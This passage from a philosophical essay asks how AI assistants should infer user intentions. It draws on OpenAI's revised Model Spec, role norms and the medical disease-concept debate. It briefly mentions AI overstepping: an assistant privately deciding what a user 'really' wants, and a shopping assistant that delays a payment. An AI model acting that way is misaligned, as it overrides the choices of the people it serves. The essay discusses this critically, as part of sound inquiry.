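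OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values well enough to handle situations their instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. The revised spec gives the example of a user who might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this and help the user think, but it shouldn't treat the decision it predicts as one the user has already made.

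Both companies therefore use the person's considered judgement as a guide but leave the decision to the person as she is now. This avoids some of the trouble over which conditions of reflection count, because the assistant doesn't have to act on a judgement it imagines she would reach. It is also a choice in favour of autonomy, which the companies limit. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Model Spec and sets the boundaries within which developers and users direct the model.

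Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples teach a model little about hard cases, because several considerations already support their answers. The angry email seems to be one of these examples, since few people would object to a word of warning. The boat is a harder case, because even a question can sway the man's decision. "Do you realise you'll be $14,000 down?" is accurate, but it counts the $12,000 he can't get back, so it encourages him to reason from sunk costs. "Would your father have liked to see it finished?" pushes him the other way, towards finishing the boat.

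A more modest policy is to correct only false beliefs and plans that won't achieve the person's own goals. The assistant would tell the man that finishing the boat will cost him $2,000 more than he can sell it for. If he had hoped to make a profit, he will probably cancel the order. If he wants to see the boat in the water, he will probably go ahead, and the assistant has no reason to object. This policy assumes little about how people should live, but it does nothing for the woman who turns off her alarm every morning, since she may have no false beliefs.

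An assistant could also keep several interpretations and look for actions that are good on all of them. The six explanations of the woman's chocolate bids differed on which bar she preferred and whether the seller's number misled her. But on all six, each bar was worth at least $6 to her, so an assistant could buy either bar for $5 without knowing which explanation was right. The difficulty is deciding which interpretations to keep. If they include the one on which she hates chocolate, no action is good on all of them, and leaving that one out requires a normative assumption.

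Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the role should negotiate those standards. A bank's fraud assistant may delay a customer's payment, but a shopping assistant that did the same would be overstepping. Role norms also give some protection to people other than the user. A school's assistant could refuse to help the head teacher because of what a school owes its applicants, without first deciding whether her partiality is a bias.

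Role norms can be bad, however. Kazeev and Phan object that if the people negotiating the standards hold bad values, the negotiation may endorse those values. They would impose their floor before the negotiation. But they too want the floor to be public, with stated reasons and numbered versions, and open to challenge from the people it affects. So the disagreement is less about whether to have a public process than about what it should be allowed to change.

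Psychiatry already decides what counts as a disorder in public, through committees that revise a published manual. Lalumera (2025), in *Health Concepts in Medicine and the Role of Philosophy*, compares such revisions to the astronomers' decision to change the definition of a planet, which excluded Pluto. She argues that people who choose a concept should also rank the purposes it might serve and ask who is entitled to set those purposes. A company might want a list of biases that protects its sales, while its customers might want one that protects their savings, and neither should choose the list alone.

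Schwartz (2014), in *Reframing the Disease Debate and Defending the Biostatistical Theory*, makes a similar point about fraud. Legislators and courts have spent centuries working out where hard bargaining ends and fraud begins. They could have drawn the line elsewhere, but judges are still justified in sending people to prison for crossing it. A public list of biases could have authority in the same way. It could also be wrong. Psychiatrists followed an official process both when they added homosexuality to their manual and when they removed it. But because the list is public, people who think it is wrong can find the entry and argue about it.

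Whatever policy they follow, developers can at least state their assumptions. Horter and colleagues said in one sentence that they had excluded stereotyping and why, so a reader who disagrees can put it back and run the test again. Stating an assumption doesn't make it any better, but it takes little effort, and if developers don't do it, users may mistake a company's opinion about sunk costs for a psychological finding.

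### Could an AI do without the concept of bias?

All of these policies assume that a helper needs to know whether a disposition is a bias. Hesslow (1993), in *Do we need a concept of disease?*, questioned a similar assumption in medicine. In an example of Hesslow's that Schwartz describes, a car owner asks a mechanic to adjust the valves so that the car will accelerate faster. It would be ridiculous for the mechanic to refuse on the grounds that nothing is wrong with the valves. He should explain any drawbacks, such as higher fuel consumption, and let the owner decide. Hesslow thinks doctors should likewise ask whether a condition has undesirable consequences and whether they can treat it safely and effectively, regardless of whether it is a disease.

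He says the same about insurance. People insure against events that are costly, hard to predict, outside their control and unwelcome to nearly everyone. Many diseases fit this description, and so do house fires. Short-sightedness is a dysfunction, but insurers needn't cover it, because it is common and cheap to correct.

Schwartz replies with Norman Daniels's theory of justice in health care. Daniels holds that people with similar talents and similar willingness to use them should have similar chances in life, and that disease takes some of those chances away. On this view, removing lead from a child's home has a claim on public money even if the lead would lower the child's IQ from 130 to 120, but a pill that raised a healthy child's IQ from 90 to 120 would have no such claim. The concept of disease distinguishes the two cases. *On the relevance and importance of the notion of disease* (Nordenfelt,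 1993) also defends the concept, because medical decisions about what counts as a disease have ethical, social and economic consequences.

Hesslow's advice suits an assistant that can talk to the person it is helping. The assistant can tell the man what the engine will cost him and ask what he wants, without deciding whether he is committing the sunk cost fallacy. If the woman at the auction wants to spend less on chocolate, the assistant can offer to hide the seller's numbers from her. It needn't tell her that anything is wrong with her, and she can refuse the offer.

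But the mechanic takes the owner's request at face value, and an assistant often can't. To judge whether a consequence is undesirable for someone, it has to know what she wants, and if it infers this from her choices, it has to decide which of them to trust. When the woman sets her alarm in the evening and turns it off in the morning, an assistant that controls the alarm must treat one of these choices as the better guide to what she wants. It would be making the same decision if it called the evening choice "more reliable" and avoided the word "bias".

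The makers of a reward model would find it even harder to follow Hesslow. They have thousands of comparisons by people who have since left, so they can't explain the drawbacks to each person and ask what they meant. They have to choose a β for every comparison, even if they choose the same one for all of them.
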